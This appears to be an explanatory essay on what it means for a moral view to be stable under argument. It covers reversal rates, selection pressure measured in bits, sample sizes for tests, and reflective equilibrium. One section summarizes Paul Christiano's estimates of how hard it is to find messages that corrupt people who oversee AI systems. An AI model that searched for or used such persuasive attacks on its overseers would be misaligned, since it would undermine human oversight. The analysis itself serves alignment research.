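# Which Arguments a Moral View Must Survive to Count as Stable

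## What it means for a moral view to be stable under argument

A moral view is stable under argument if further argument would not lead its holder to give it up. Philosophers and people who plan for very capable AI systems care about stability because they want to distinguish settled moral opinions from those whose holders haven't yet heard the strongest objection. Whether a view is stable depends on which arguments count as "further argument", so calling a view stable has no definite meaning until someone specifies them.

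Ana thinks eating meat is permissible. Her friends have told her that animals suffer on farms and that she could live well on beans, but she still orders the lamb. If "no argument would change her mind" covers only what her friends say over dinner, the claim is probably true. But it could also cover every possible text of up to ten thousand words. One of those texts, which nobody has written, might start from how Ana felt about a dog she once owned and lead her, by steps she finds natural, to conclude that she can't justify the lamb. Another might persuade her with an invented study about pain in sheep. If either text would work, the claim is false on this wider reading, even though Ana is the same on both readings.

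People who call a moral view stable could have any of four standards in mind:

- Ana's view must survive the arguments people actually raise, whether in print, in a classroom or at dinner.
- It must survive every argument up to some length, including those nobody has thought of.
- It must survive the arguments of a trusted source, meaning a person, group or system that isn't trying to move her to a conclusion chosen beforehand.
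- It must survive whatever arguments an idealized Ana, with more information, more time or better reasoning, would accept.

### Stability as a relation

Stability is a relation between a view, a hearer and a reference set. The hearer is the person or system whose view someone is testing. The reference set is the collection of arguments the view has to survive. An argument is any text offered as a reason for or against the view; whether it must also be a good reason depends on the standard. A reversal happens when the hearer gives up the view after hearing one argument or several in a row.

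Ana's view is stable in the worst case if no argument in the reference set reverses it, so one successful argument, however obscure, is enough to show that it isn't. Stability in the average case depends on how often each argument turns up. Defining it therefore requires a reference distribution, which is the reference set together with the probability of drawing each argument from it. The reversal rate is the probability that one argument drawn this way reverses Ana's view, and her view is stable on average if that rate is low.

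Suppose the reference set contains twenty arguments from a course reader on animal ethics, and exactly one of them would change Ana's mind. Her view fails in the worst case. If she is equally likely to meet each argument, the reversal rate is 5 percent, which many people would call stable. But if the argument that changes her mind is so common that it makes up half of what she hears, the rate is 50 percent, even though the twenty arguments and her responses to them are the same.

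*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether training a language model on moral argumentation made its verdicts steadier. Swapping the order of the options in morally ambiguous scenarios flipped the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of pairs before training and 6.6 percent after. When conflicts were told from each party's side, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story almost as often after training (44.0 percent) as before (45.3 percent). Putting arbitrary demonstrations in the original model's prompt, without training, cut order flips to 4.3 percent but raised agreement with the narrator to 48.8 percent. Neither a new order nor a new narrator is an argument, so these figures don't measure stability under argument. They do suggest that firmness under one kind of challenge is poor evidence of firmness under another.

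### Why the hearer belongs in the definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument would persuade every possible mind. If he is right, even a good argument against eating meat would fail to move some possible hearers, so the stability of a moral view depends on who hears the arguments as well as on the view and the arguments themselves. Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false, so he expects at least one possible mind to reject any given argument, however convincing it seems to people.

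Yudkowsky then gives a mechanical version, in which a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind assents to some persuasive argument. An engineer could build a near copy with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so that the copy dissents. No law of physics forbids this, and the grey man can do it however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments.

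The grey man is a somewhat unfair example, since few people would call his host reasonable. Yudkowsky also gives a less extreme one. Two reasoners see four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel, and both correctly apply Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. One puts the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, because they began with different beliefs about the barrel.

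The grey man example also works in reverse. For any text, however weak, an engineer could describe a mind that drops its view of meat on reading it. So if a view had to be stable for every possible hearer, it would fail the test as soon as the reference set contained a single text.

None of this shows that actual people differ much. Yudkowsky allows that some sequence of arguments might compel every neurologically intact human, and whether one exists is a question about human psychology. On the related question of whether most people will eventually converge in ethics, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that they probably won't, and that the moral agreement reached so far is weak evidence that they will. If that's right, a finding about Ana doesn't apply to her neighbor. It may not apply to Ana next year either, since after a winter of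 reading about farms she will bring different beliefs to the same arguments.

### What to fix before a test

"Eating meat is permissible" is too vague to test. Suppose someone describes a broiler shed to Ana and she replies that she never meant that sort of meat. A tester could report that she gave up her view or that she only clarified it, depending on which result the tester wants. To prevent this, the tester can first write down a more precise view, such as "it is morally permissible for a healthy adult who has other food to buy and eat chicken from an ordinary supermarket." How the tester describes the case also needs care, at least with language models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Sachdeva (2026) retold the same dilemmas from another point of view, and the models' verdicts flipped 24.3 percent of the time.

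A test of stability also needs a rule for what counts as giving the view up. The simplest rule is to count a changed verdict, as when Ana first says "permissible" and later says "wrong". She might instead say that she no longer knows, and the tester should decide beforehand whether that counts. Another rule uses confidence. If an argument lowers Ana's confidence from 90 percent to 55, she has given up the view if the threshold is 70 percent, but not if it is 50. Neither threshold is the right one, but a tester who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can get either result.

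Both a change of verdict and a change of degree can be worth recording. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gave younger and older adults counterarguments to their judgments on moral dilemmas, and analyzed separately whether each judgment reversed and how far it moved. It measured distance as the absolute difference between the judgments before and after, so a participant who moved toward the counterargument scored the same as one who moved equally far away from it. Anyone testing Ana would want to record the direction as well.

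Behavior is a third thing to measure, and it can vary independently of the other two. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) reports that after students studied standard philosophical materials on the subject, meat purchases fell from 30 to 23 percent of all purchases at campus dining locations. Among purchases of at least $4.99, they fell from 51 to 42 percent. This is good evidence that ordinary arguments can change what students in southern California buy. It doesn't show how many students reversed their moral view, because students can buy less meat while still thinking it permissible, or keep buying it after deciding it's wrong.

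Finally, the change has to last for some stated time. Ana may concede the point at night and wake up unpersuaded. A tester who asks her only straight after the argument will record a reversal that a tester who waits a week will miss. Engineers often call a system stable when it returns to rest after a push, and in that sense Ana's view is stable. But Ana hears other things during a longer wait, so the tester can no longer be sure what influenced her answer.

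### Two meanings of "reflective equilibrium"

The nearest established idea in philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method in which a person begins with considered judgments, the ones she makes when she knows enough, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and continues until they agree.

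Ana, for instance, judges that eating chicken is fine and that kicking a dog is wrong. The principle that animal pain doesn't matter fits the first judgment but conflicts with the second. She might instead try the principle that causing animals pain is wrong unless it serves a human need. Then she has to decide whether liking the taste of chicken counts as a need. She could stretch the definition of "need" to include it, or give up her judgment that eating chicken is fine. Either change would make her principle and her judgments agree.

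In this sense, equilibrium is a person's present state of coherence, and she can lose it later. The encyclopedia's 2021 edition of *Reflective Equilibrium* states that "there need be no assurance the reflective equilibrium is stable". People revise their views when new considerations come up. Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points".

Other writers, many of them discussing AI, use "reflective equilibrium" for a final state, the views a person would hold, and keep, after considering all moral arguments. This is an understandable extension of the first use, since Rawls's own ideal has the person consider all the relevant philosophical arguments, though he doubted that anyone could. Final equilibrium by definition includes stability under every moral argument, while present equilibrium doesn't guarantee stability under any. If someone shows that Ana's judgments and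 principles fit together and then says she is in reflective equilibrium, readers may think that no further argument could change her views.

The 2021 edition also describes an "optimal" equilibrium, in which a person is no longer inclined to revise anything. This is closer to stability, but not the same. Ana's lack of inclination to revise reflects her current attitude toward considerations she has already met, whereas stability depends on how she would respond to the ones she hasn't.

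Reflection may also have no final state, or more than one. Critics of the method point out that someone can keep changing her mind while the facts stay the same, or can make her judgments and principles fit in several different combinations. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up. Ana might hear about suffering on farms before or after she hears about the herders who live by their animals, and become confident of a different conclusion in each case. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values under-defined when small differences in how reflection goes lead her to confident but very different views. This seems to be a problem for any test that starts once Ana has settled, because each of her possible conclusions might pass it, and the result would not show that she could have settled elsewhere.

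### Why anyone wants a stopping sign

People want to know whether a view is stable because they can't reflect forever, and if further argument wouldn't change the view, that seems to be a sign that they can stop. Stability matters little in Ana's case, because she can choose a different dinner next week.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and then put off irreversible choices, such as how to settle the stars, while it works out what is of value. He imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. They would need some way to tell when they had finished, and the stability of their moral views is the obvious candidate.

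The same need arises, possibly much sooner, for anyone who would hand lasting decisions to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided the AIs first meet certain conditions. One is coherence, meaning that their desires should be fairly consistent and change only for good reasons. Another is the absence of lock-in, meaning that they should stay willing to change their values in light of new evidence. No system could meet both conditions if stability meant never changing. An AI could meet both by resisting bad arguments and changing its values in response to good ones, but whoever checks it would then need a way to tell which arguments are good.

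MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell capable AIs to figure out what is right and then do it. He would have them do the moral philosophy and supply the arguments while people make the judgments, and would hand decisions over to the AIs gradually, perhaps over a very long time. Stability would still be a problem under this plan, because people's moral views would be exposed to arguments written by AIs.

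Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, worries about two ways a tester can go wrong here. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai counts it among humanity's flaws that plausible-sounding philosophical arguments can easily manipulate people. In the discussion below the post, he adds that people might end their reflection early out of collective overconfidence. So Ana may change her mind only because an argument was slickly written, or keep her view because she stopped looking too soon.

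### Truth and stubbornness

A stable view can be false. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who spent his life working out how people should live and was far ahead of his time on many questions, but still thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good things without it. We can't test how stable his view was, and a good abolitionist might have quickly changed his mind. But the case shows that someone can reflect long and ably and still hold a terrible view.

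The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who starts from the conviction that morality requires killing at random. If he is sure enough of it, he might adjust his other beliefs to fit and reach reflective equilibrium. Defenders of the method compare him to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who apparently follows scientific procedure and still produces unreasonable findings. They also say that the method can justify a person in holding a belief without guaranteeing that the belief is true. That seems a fair defense, but it means that a moral view's stability doesn't establish its truth.

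True views can be unstable, too. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often language models abandoned a correct answer after being shown a coherent argument for a wrong option. The study could measure stability alongside accuracy because its questions have known answers. Nobody has an answer key for Ana's question, which is probably why people are tempted to judge answers to it by their stability instead.

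Stubbornness is the more awkward problem. Suppose that Ana's brother Luis also holds that eating meat is permissible, and decided years ago that nothing he hears will count against it. His reversal rate is zero on any reference distribution, and he passes in the worst case too, so both tests count his view as stable because he refuses to reconsider it. An idealization that removed his stubbornness might give a different result, but it's debatable whether the idealized hearer would still be Luis.

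Checking whether Luis's beliefs fit together doesn't reveal the problem either. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warns, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that the mutual support among a person's beliefs may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Luis ignores many objections to his view. If Ana differs from him, it is in how she responds to arguments that ought to succeed. A tester could correct a factual mistake that each of them makes about how chickens live, and see who accepts the correction.

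## Counting changes of mind and allowing for selected arguments

The average-case and worst-case tests can disagree about the same view, as they did over Ana's course reader. Their formulas are two ends of one scale, and a view's place on that scale depends on how hard somebody has looked for an argument that works.

### The average and the worst case

Let r(Q) be the probability that Ana gives up her view on hearing the argument Q, and let µ(Q) be the probability of drawing Q from the reference distribution. Then, taking the sum and the maximum over the whole reference set:

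- reversal rate: p = Σ µ(Q) · r(Q)
- worst case: w = max r(Q)

Average-case stability requires a low p, and worst-case stability requires a w of zero. p is a better guide than w to whether Ana will still eat chicken after a term of ordinary reading. But p alone can mislead her if somebody badly wants her to stop and has time to prepare arguments.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked on a similar problem about probabilities. Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, introduced the term "resiliency" for how well a probability holds up as other facts come in. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, in *Divergent Level-Relative Chances and the General Principle*, states the measure for probabilities that are already conditional on something. In the simpler unconditional case, the resiliency of the probability of A over a set of propositions F₁, F₂ and so on is

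1 − max |P(A) − P(A given Fᵢ)|

This score is one minus the largest shift in probability that any proposition in the set would produce. It is a worst-case measure, so a score of 1 means that no proposition in the set would change the probability.

Skyrms has to choose the set too, and the resiliency of the same probability depends on that choice. The probability that a die will land on 2 is one sixth. If the set contains only the proposition that the die landed on 3 yesterday, nothing shifts and the resiliency is 1. Adding the proposition that today's throw will be even can raise the probability to one third, so the resiliency falls to 5/6. Adding a prediction of a 2 from a perfectly reliable crystal ball lowers it to 1/6. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses these propositions to illustrate how much different facts can add to a known chance. He also notes that a set broad enough to include A itself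 has to leave out anything that logically settles whether A is true, since a proposition that entails "not 2" would reduce the probability to zero. For Ana, the bare sentence "eating chicken is wrong" would be such a proposition, and it would not count as an argument.

A tester who cares about reversals should change the formula to count only falls in confidence before applying it to Ana. The absolute-value bars make it count rises too, so an argument that lifts her confidence from 60 percent to 95 percent lowers her resiliency to 0.65, even though it moves her further from giving up her view.

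One could also try to avoid choosing a set of arguments by including everything. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies a rule from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that ties belief to resiliently high credence, or degree of confidence. Roughly, a proposition is stable if its probability would stay above a threshold, such as one half, no matter what the person learned that was compatible with it. Suppose Ana is 90 percent confident that eating chicken is permissible, and she divides that 90 percent equally among three rival accounts of why. The worst she can learn is that two of them are false. That leaves 30 points against 10, or 75 percent, so her view survives. If she had divided the same 90 percent among ten accounts, the worst case would leave 9 points against 10, or 47 percent, and her view would fail. So two equally confident people can have different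 worst cases because they arrived at their confidence differently. This seems right, though few people could list their accounts.

EA Forum's *Credal resilience* calls a credence more resilient the less its holder expects it to change in response to new evidence. Another version of the entry, EA Forum's *credal resilience*, gives the example of someone who has good evidence that a coin is fair. After seeing four heads in a row, she'll still put the chance of another at about one half. The entry adds that new information is usually worth more to people whose credences are less resilient, since it is more likely to change them. So if Ana's credence in her moral view isn't very resilient, she has a reason to keep reading.

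"Expects to change" must refer to the size of the change, not its direction. Someone who follows Bayes's rule can't expect her confidence to fall on average, because if she did, she would already have lowered it. This gives a rough check on reversal rates. If Ana is 90 percent confident, she must expect her later confidence to average 90 percent, so she can't give more than a 20 percent chance to its falling to one half or below. Even if she became certain in every other case, a larger chance would pull the average under 90 percent. If arguments bring her down to one half 40 percent of the time, she either misjudged what she would hear or isn't revising as the rule requires. The check is only rough because Bayes's rule deals with new evidence, and some arguments only point out what follows from things Ana already believes.

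### What selection does

Now suppose that one argument in a thousand reverses Ana's view and the rest leave it unchanged, so p is 0.1 percent. Her friend Tom repeats whatever argument he last heard, and he almost always fails to change her mind. Marta collects a hundred arguments, works out which of them, if any, would change Ana's mind, and presents only that one.

Each argument Marta collects has a probability 1 − p of being useless to her. If she draws them independently, the probability that all n are useless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so she succeeds with probability

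1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a hundred arguments to pick from, the chance is 9.5 percent, and with a thousand it is 63 percent. Ana could truthfully say of her evenings with Tom and Marta that a friend gave her one argument about meat. But the reversal rate of 0.1 percent is correct only for Tom's chance of changing her mind, and it understates Marta's by a factor of more than six hundred.

While n times p is small, Marta's chance of success is close to n times p, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles that chance. Later draws add less, and at three thousand draws she succeeds 95 percent of the time. If p were exactly zero, she would never succeed however long she searched, so the worst-case test needs no allowance for selection. But a tester who has only sampled arguments can't establish that p is zero.

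Marta may honestly believe every word of the argument she brings, and it may be a good one. Whether Ana can tell that someone has been choosing arguments for her, and what she should do about it, are separate questions.

### Measuring selection in bits

The formula requires knowing n, but people who pick arguments rarely keep count. An editor may have rejected forty submissions, and a speaker may have spent ten years of talks dropping lines that didn't work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that doesn't require knowing how the arguments were selected. He was asking how hard it would be to find a message that corrupts a person helping to oversee an AI system.

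Christiano starts from µ, a distribution over the queries someone might put to that person. He imagines choosing a way of generating queries at random from all the ways he could think of that aren't actively malicious. One might be to type random characters, and another to ask about something that happened in his own life. The complexity of a single query is then −log µ(Q), which is large when the query is improbable. For a source that produces queries with its own probabilities η(Q), the complexity is

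the largest value, over all Q, of log (η(Q) / µ(Q))

This is the logarithm of the largest ratio, across all queries, of the source's probability of producing a query to µ's probability of producing it. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Christiano describes it informally as the log of the number of samples someone would have to draw from µ to get one sample from η.

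Marta can only bring Ana arguments she has collected, and the chance that a particular argument Q turns up at least once in n draws is at most n times µ(Q). So even if she picks the best of the n, the ratio η(Q)/µ(Q) is at most n, and its logarithm is at most log₂ n. That is at most about 6.6 bits for a hundred draws and about 10 for a thousand.

The measure is most useful for bounding a source's reversal rate. If a source applies at most k bits of selection, it can't make any argument more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it is under µ, so its reversal rate can't exceed 2ᵏ times p. This holds for the editor, the speaker, and people whose methods nobody has described. If p is 0.1 percent, a source limited to 5 bits reverses the view at most 3.2 percent of the time. At 10 bits the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it gives no protection.

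Selection pressure therefore connects the average case with the worst. At zero bits, the source is just µ, and its success rate is p. At k bits, the highest success rate a source can achieve is the average of r(Q) over the most effective 1/2ᵏ of arguments, measured by µ. As k grows, that share shrinks toward the single most effective argument, and that rate approaches w. A claim that Ana's view is stable "up to 5 bits" is more informative than a claim about either extreme, and a tester can check it.

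The two complexities are easy to confuse. Any particular 300-word text about chickens is very improbable because there are so many ways to write one, so −log µ(Q) may be hundreds of bits even when Tom has said the first thing that came into his head. In that case Tom's source is µ itself and its selection pressure is zero, so a text's improbability is not evidence that anyone selected it. To estimate selection, a tester has to compare how often the source produces an argument with how often µ does, and it probably makes sense to count all texts that make the same case as one argument.

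Christiano was sure his definition wasn't the right one and expected a better one to replace it. One weakness is that a single strange text can determine the maximum. If a source behaves exactly like µ except that, once in a million draws, it produces a text that µ never would, its complexity is infinite. He suggests a smoothed version, which uses the complexity of the least complex distribution within a small distance ε of the real one. The bound on the reversal rate then becomes 2ᵏp + ε.

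### Christiano's two guesses

Christiano considers how many random queries it would take to find an attack, meaning a message that corrupts a careful person, such as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has been briefed on the known problems. He estimates that someone writing a query every 30 seconds in a forty-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that a little deliberate selection would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which would make it feasible to check whether a hundred million random queries contain one. He would be surprised if they did. He therefore feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) are free of attacks and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin.

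*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which discusses Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification*, converts these numbers into lengths of text. A set of 10⁸ inputs roughly corresponds to 10 words of typical English, and a set of 10³⁰ to 38 words. Most arguments about eating meat are longer than 38 words.

Neither figure should be applied to Ana. Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that stops a person from cooperating, so that she stops being honest, being helpful or following instructions. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists a misleading philosophical argument as one possible attack, alongside blackmail, so the two cases overlap somewhat. But Ana can stop believing that chicken is permissible while remaining as honest and helpful as before, and one fact about broiler sheds might be enough to change her mind. Her moral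 view is probably far easier to reverse than a briefed researcher's willingness to cooperate. The figures are also one person's intuitions from a thought experiment. The search he describes would provide evidence, but he was only proposing it.

### How many clean draws a test needs

A tester has to estimate p by drawing arguments and trying them on Ana. A draw is clean if it causes no reversal. If p were 1 percent, the probability of 300 clean draws in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So a tester who sees 300 clean draws can say, at 95 percent confidence, that p is below about 1 percent. After m clean draws, the 95 percent upper limit on p is close to 3 divided by m.

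That may be good enough for Tom. Marta, with a thousand arguments to choose from, would almost always succeed if p were 1 percent. Keeping her chance of success below 5 percent requires 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ < 0.05, so p must be under about 0.005 percent, or one in 19,500. Establishing that at 95 percent confidence takes about 58,000 clean draws.

The tester needs about 58 clean draws for each argument the selector can look through, regardless of the size of the search or the true value of p.

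| Arguments the selector draws | Success rate if p = 0.1% | Selection pressure, at most | Clean draws needed to hold success below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 bits | 59 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.3 bits | about 580 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.6 bits | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.0 bits | about 58,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 11.6 bits | about 175,000 |

By the same ratio, 300 clean draws protect only against a selector who can look through no more than five arguments. Anyone preparing for a debate looks through more than that, and a program that generates and scores arguments would look through more than any row of the table covers.

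To allow for one reversal and still keep Marta's chance of passing under 5 percent, the tester needs a larger sample, of about 92,000, with no more than one reversal in it. The tester must also fix the sample size beforehand. These figures don't apply if the tester stops when the results look good or keeps going after a bad result to dilute it.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The draws have to be independent. Suppose a tester rewords each of thirty arguments two thousand times, producing 60,000 texts. If every rewording of an argument affects Ana in the same way, the tester has made thirty draws, and thirty clean draws show only that p is below about 10 percent.

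Ana also has to meet each argument as if she hadn't heard the others. At five minutes an argument and forty hours a week, 58,000 of them would take her more than two years, and long before then she would have become bored, changed her mind about eating meat, or learned enough to be an expert. A tester can reset a language model by opening a new conversation but can't reset Ana, so samples this large are practical for models but not for people. A tester could instead give one argument each to 58,000 people who resemble Ana, but that would measure an average over the group and could miss an argument that works on Ana for a personal reason, such as having a dog.

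The formula for Marta's success also assumes that reversals depend on the argument and not on Ana's mood. A p of 0.1 percent could mean that one argument in a thousand reverses Ana whenever she hears it, or that every argument has a one in a thousand chance of reversing her, depending on whether she slept badly. Tom does equally well in both cases. Marta has her 63 percent chance of success in the first case, but in the second no argument is better than any other, so her reading doesn't help her. A tester can tell the cases apart by resetting the hearer, presenting a successful argument again several times, and seeing whether it keeps working.

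Finally, Marta has to predict which arguments will work. Suppose she always recognizes an argument that would reverse Ana but also wrongly picks out 1 percent of the useless ones. Among a thousand arguments, she'll pick out on average one real success and ten false ones. She can't tell them apart, so if she chooses one at random, she succeeds about 9 percent of the time. A longer search won't help, because she applies only about 6.5 bits of selection however many arguments she reads. So the 63 percent is a ceiling for someone who reads a thousand arguments, and a selector who knows Ana only slightly may fall far short of it. It would be risky to count on that, since people who have known Ana for years may predict her very well, and so may anyone who can practice on a good simulation of her.

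### Single arguments and conversations

So far Ana has heard one argument and given her answer, but real persuasion usually takes longer. If she hears a thousand unselected arguments, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of permanently reversing her view, her chance of giving it up is again 63 percent. The formula is the same as Marta's, but here Ana hears every argument herself. A tester who reports a reversal rate per argument should therefore also say how many arguments the hearer is likely to hear.

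Arguments can also change someone's mind together when none of them would alone. Ana might hear that a dog's pain matters for its own sake and agree without changing what she eats. Another day, she might hear that chickens feel pain much as dogs do, and again change nothing. If she hears the two arguments in a row, she may decide to stop eating chicken. Clean draws of single arguments would miss this effect, however many the tester made. A course reader with twenty arguments yields 6,840 ordered sequences of three different arguments and about 1.86 million sequences of five, so a tester who can go through all twenty arguments in an afternoon can only sample the sequences.

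Conversation makes selection more powerful, because Marta can watch how Ana responds and choose her next remark accordingly. Suppose she thinks of four things to say at each turn and picks the best. That is at most 2 bits of selection a turn, and most people take about that much care in an argument they want to win. But the bits add up, and after ten turns the limit is 20 bits, equivalent to picking the best of about a million whole conversations. Marta will usually do worse than that, since she can't see how the conversation will end when she chooses her third remark, but her mild choices can still amount to heavy selection without any deliberate search.

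Ana can rebut arguments, though, and so can other people. Suppose Marta's argument relies on a study of pain in sheep, and Ana gives up her view. Ten minutes later Luis points out that nobody can find the study, and she returns to her original view. Whether this counts as a reversal depends on what the claim of stability is for. If Ana would have done something in those ten minutes that she couldn't undo, such as signing over her savings to a campaign, the reversal should count, because the rebuttal came too late to prevent it. If the claim is about what she'll believe after hearing both sides, the reversal shouldn't count, provided she could have expected to hear the rebuttal.

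A tester who searches a library for the one reply that will restore Ana's view is selecting arguments as Marta did, but for the other side. The rebuttals should come from the reference distribution, or from a source under the same limit on selection as the original argument. If no such reply is likely to reach Ana, the reversal stands. If Luis may reply to Marta, she may also answer him, so the tester has to fix in advance how many turns each side gets.

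The simplest approach is to record both how often Ana gives up her view at any point in a conversation and how often she has given it up at the end. If she gives it up in forty of a thousand conversations but returns to it by the end in thirty of those, the rates are 4 percent and 1 percent, and readers can use whichever fits their decision. The final rate can still depend on who speaks last. If Ana sides with whichever of Marta and Luis speaks last, a low final rate from only one order would merely reflect that order. Running every conversation in both orders will reveal this.

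## Testing against the arguments people actually raise

Calculating a reversal rate requires µ, the probability of drawing each argument. The most direct way to get µ is to collect the arguments people already make about eating meat (the pool) and count how often each one appears.

### Fixing the pool

A tester first has to decide whose arguments count. The group could be everyone who writes in English, everyone in Ana's town, or only the people she is likely to talk to. The period matters too, because people raise different arguments about chicken during a bird flu outbreak than they do in a quiet month. The medium also matters. A two-line post, a documentary and a long talk with a friend can all make the same case, but the friend can see how Ana reacts and adjust.

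A specific version of the standard might be "the arguments about eating chicken that appeared in five named newspapers and on one named platform between January and June 2026, weighted by number of readers." Another tester could rebuild that pool and check the result.

To sample arguments closer to Ana's own life, the tester could have software log everything that appears on her screen for a month, pick out the texts that offer a reason for or against eating chicken, group those that make the same case, and draw from them at random. This is easy to do, but Ana scrolls past footage of farms because she dislikes it. Counting every argument that appears on her screen would include some she never took in, while counting only those she has read would let her habit of looking away help her pass.

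### Three pools for Ana

Suppose people make four arguments about meat, and each has a fixed chance of making Ana give up her view, whether she comes across it in a philosophy seminar, in a social media feed, or in a briefing book split evenly between the two sides. The numbers here are invented.

| Argument | Chance that it reverses Ana | Share in the seminar | Share in the feed | Share in the briefing book |
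|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' interests count as much as similar human ones | 10% | 60% | 1% | 20% |
| Conditions in broiler sheds are cruel | 2% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Meat is bad for the climate | 1% | 10% | 29% | 15% |
| People have always eaten meat | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Reversal rate | | 6.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The seminar's rate is about six times the feed's. The briefing book's editors chose an even split between the two sides, and that choice affects the result as much as the seminar leader's reading list does, so the book isn't neutral. If one side has much better arguments, an even split gives the weaker side more room than it would earn in open discussion.

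### Once or a million times

One post about a broiler shed might appear a million times in a month, while a careful essay on animal minds appears once. A tester who samples from all texts will almost never draw the essay, but sampling from distinct arguments would make it as likely to be drawn as the post. Giving the four arguments in the table equal weight would raise the feed's reversal rate from 1 percent to just over 3 percent, because the argument about animals' interests would make up 25 percent of draws instead of 1 percent.

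Which rule to use depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what Ana will believe after a year of scrolling should probably weight each argument by the chance that she meets it at least once. The formula for Marta's search gives this chance too, with the argument's share of what Ana reads in place of p. After a thousand arguments, Ana is almost certain to have met both an argument that makes up 1 percent of her feed and one that makes up 30 percent, so the two should count about equally. She has only a 1 percent chance of having met an argument with a share of one in 100,000. Under this rule, an argument repeated a million times counts for much more than one made once, but not a million times more.

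Hearing an argument again also tells Ana how many people agree with it, so the rule is not quite right to assume that repetition adds little. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and rate their confidence in each verdict. Some participants then learned only what share of the forum's users disagreed with them. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group. Where their confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

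None of those participants had seen an argument. So a tester who shows Ana a post with its 40,000 likes is testing her view against both, and should remove the likes if the claim is about arguments. Philosophers disagree about whether widespread disagreement is a reason to doubt one's view. A tester who thinks it is can add "most people disagree with you" to the pool as a separate argument.

### Why sample real arguments at all

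A tester can apply this standard right away by drawing 300 arguments from last month's newspapers and seeing how Ana responds to them. Other standards are harder to apply. Nobody can list every possible text of ten thousand words or interview an idealized Ana, and a tester who wants a trusted source must first find one and show that it deserves trust.

The result also answers a practical question. If Ana is deciding whether to buy a share in a chicken farm, she wants to know whether she'll still approve of it in five years. An argument that nobody will make to her in that time doesn't affect the answer, even if hearing it would change her mind.

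### What ordinary argument does to moral opinion

Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have tested whether the arguments people make about a moral position predict how its popularity will change. They assume that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mostly persuade conservatives. If so, a position that people can easily defend on grounds of harm and fairness can win converts among both liberals and conservatives.

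The group's 2019 study covered 74 issues. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives same-sex marriage as an example of an issue on which opinion changes fast, because supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia changes more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used the theory to make forecasts based on a score called argument advantage. To calculate it, they ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder, and show them a list of generic arguments like "someone acts unfairly". Each person ticks the arguments that support their own answer, then the ones they expect the other side to use. For each argument about harm, fairness or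 liberty, the researchers subtract the share of people who ticked it in support of "no" from the share who ticked it in support of "yes". The score is the average of these differences and runs from −1 to 1. It is about the same whether respondents agree or disagree with the position.

The forecast assumes that a position's popularity y drifts at a constant rate on the logit scale, log(y / (1 − y)), which keeps y between 0 and 100 percent. The yearly drift is

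c = α + β × (argument advantage)

Fitting this model to American survey data up to 2018 gave an α of 0.00 and a β of 0.24. So a position with 50 percent support and an argument advantage of 0.3 should gain 0.072 a year on the logit scale and reach about 67 percent after ten years.

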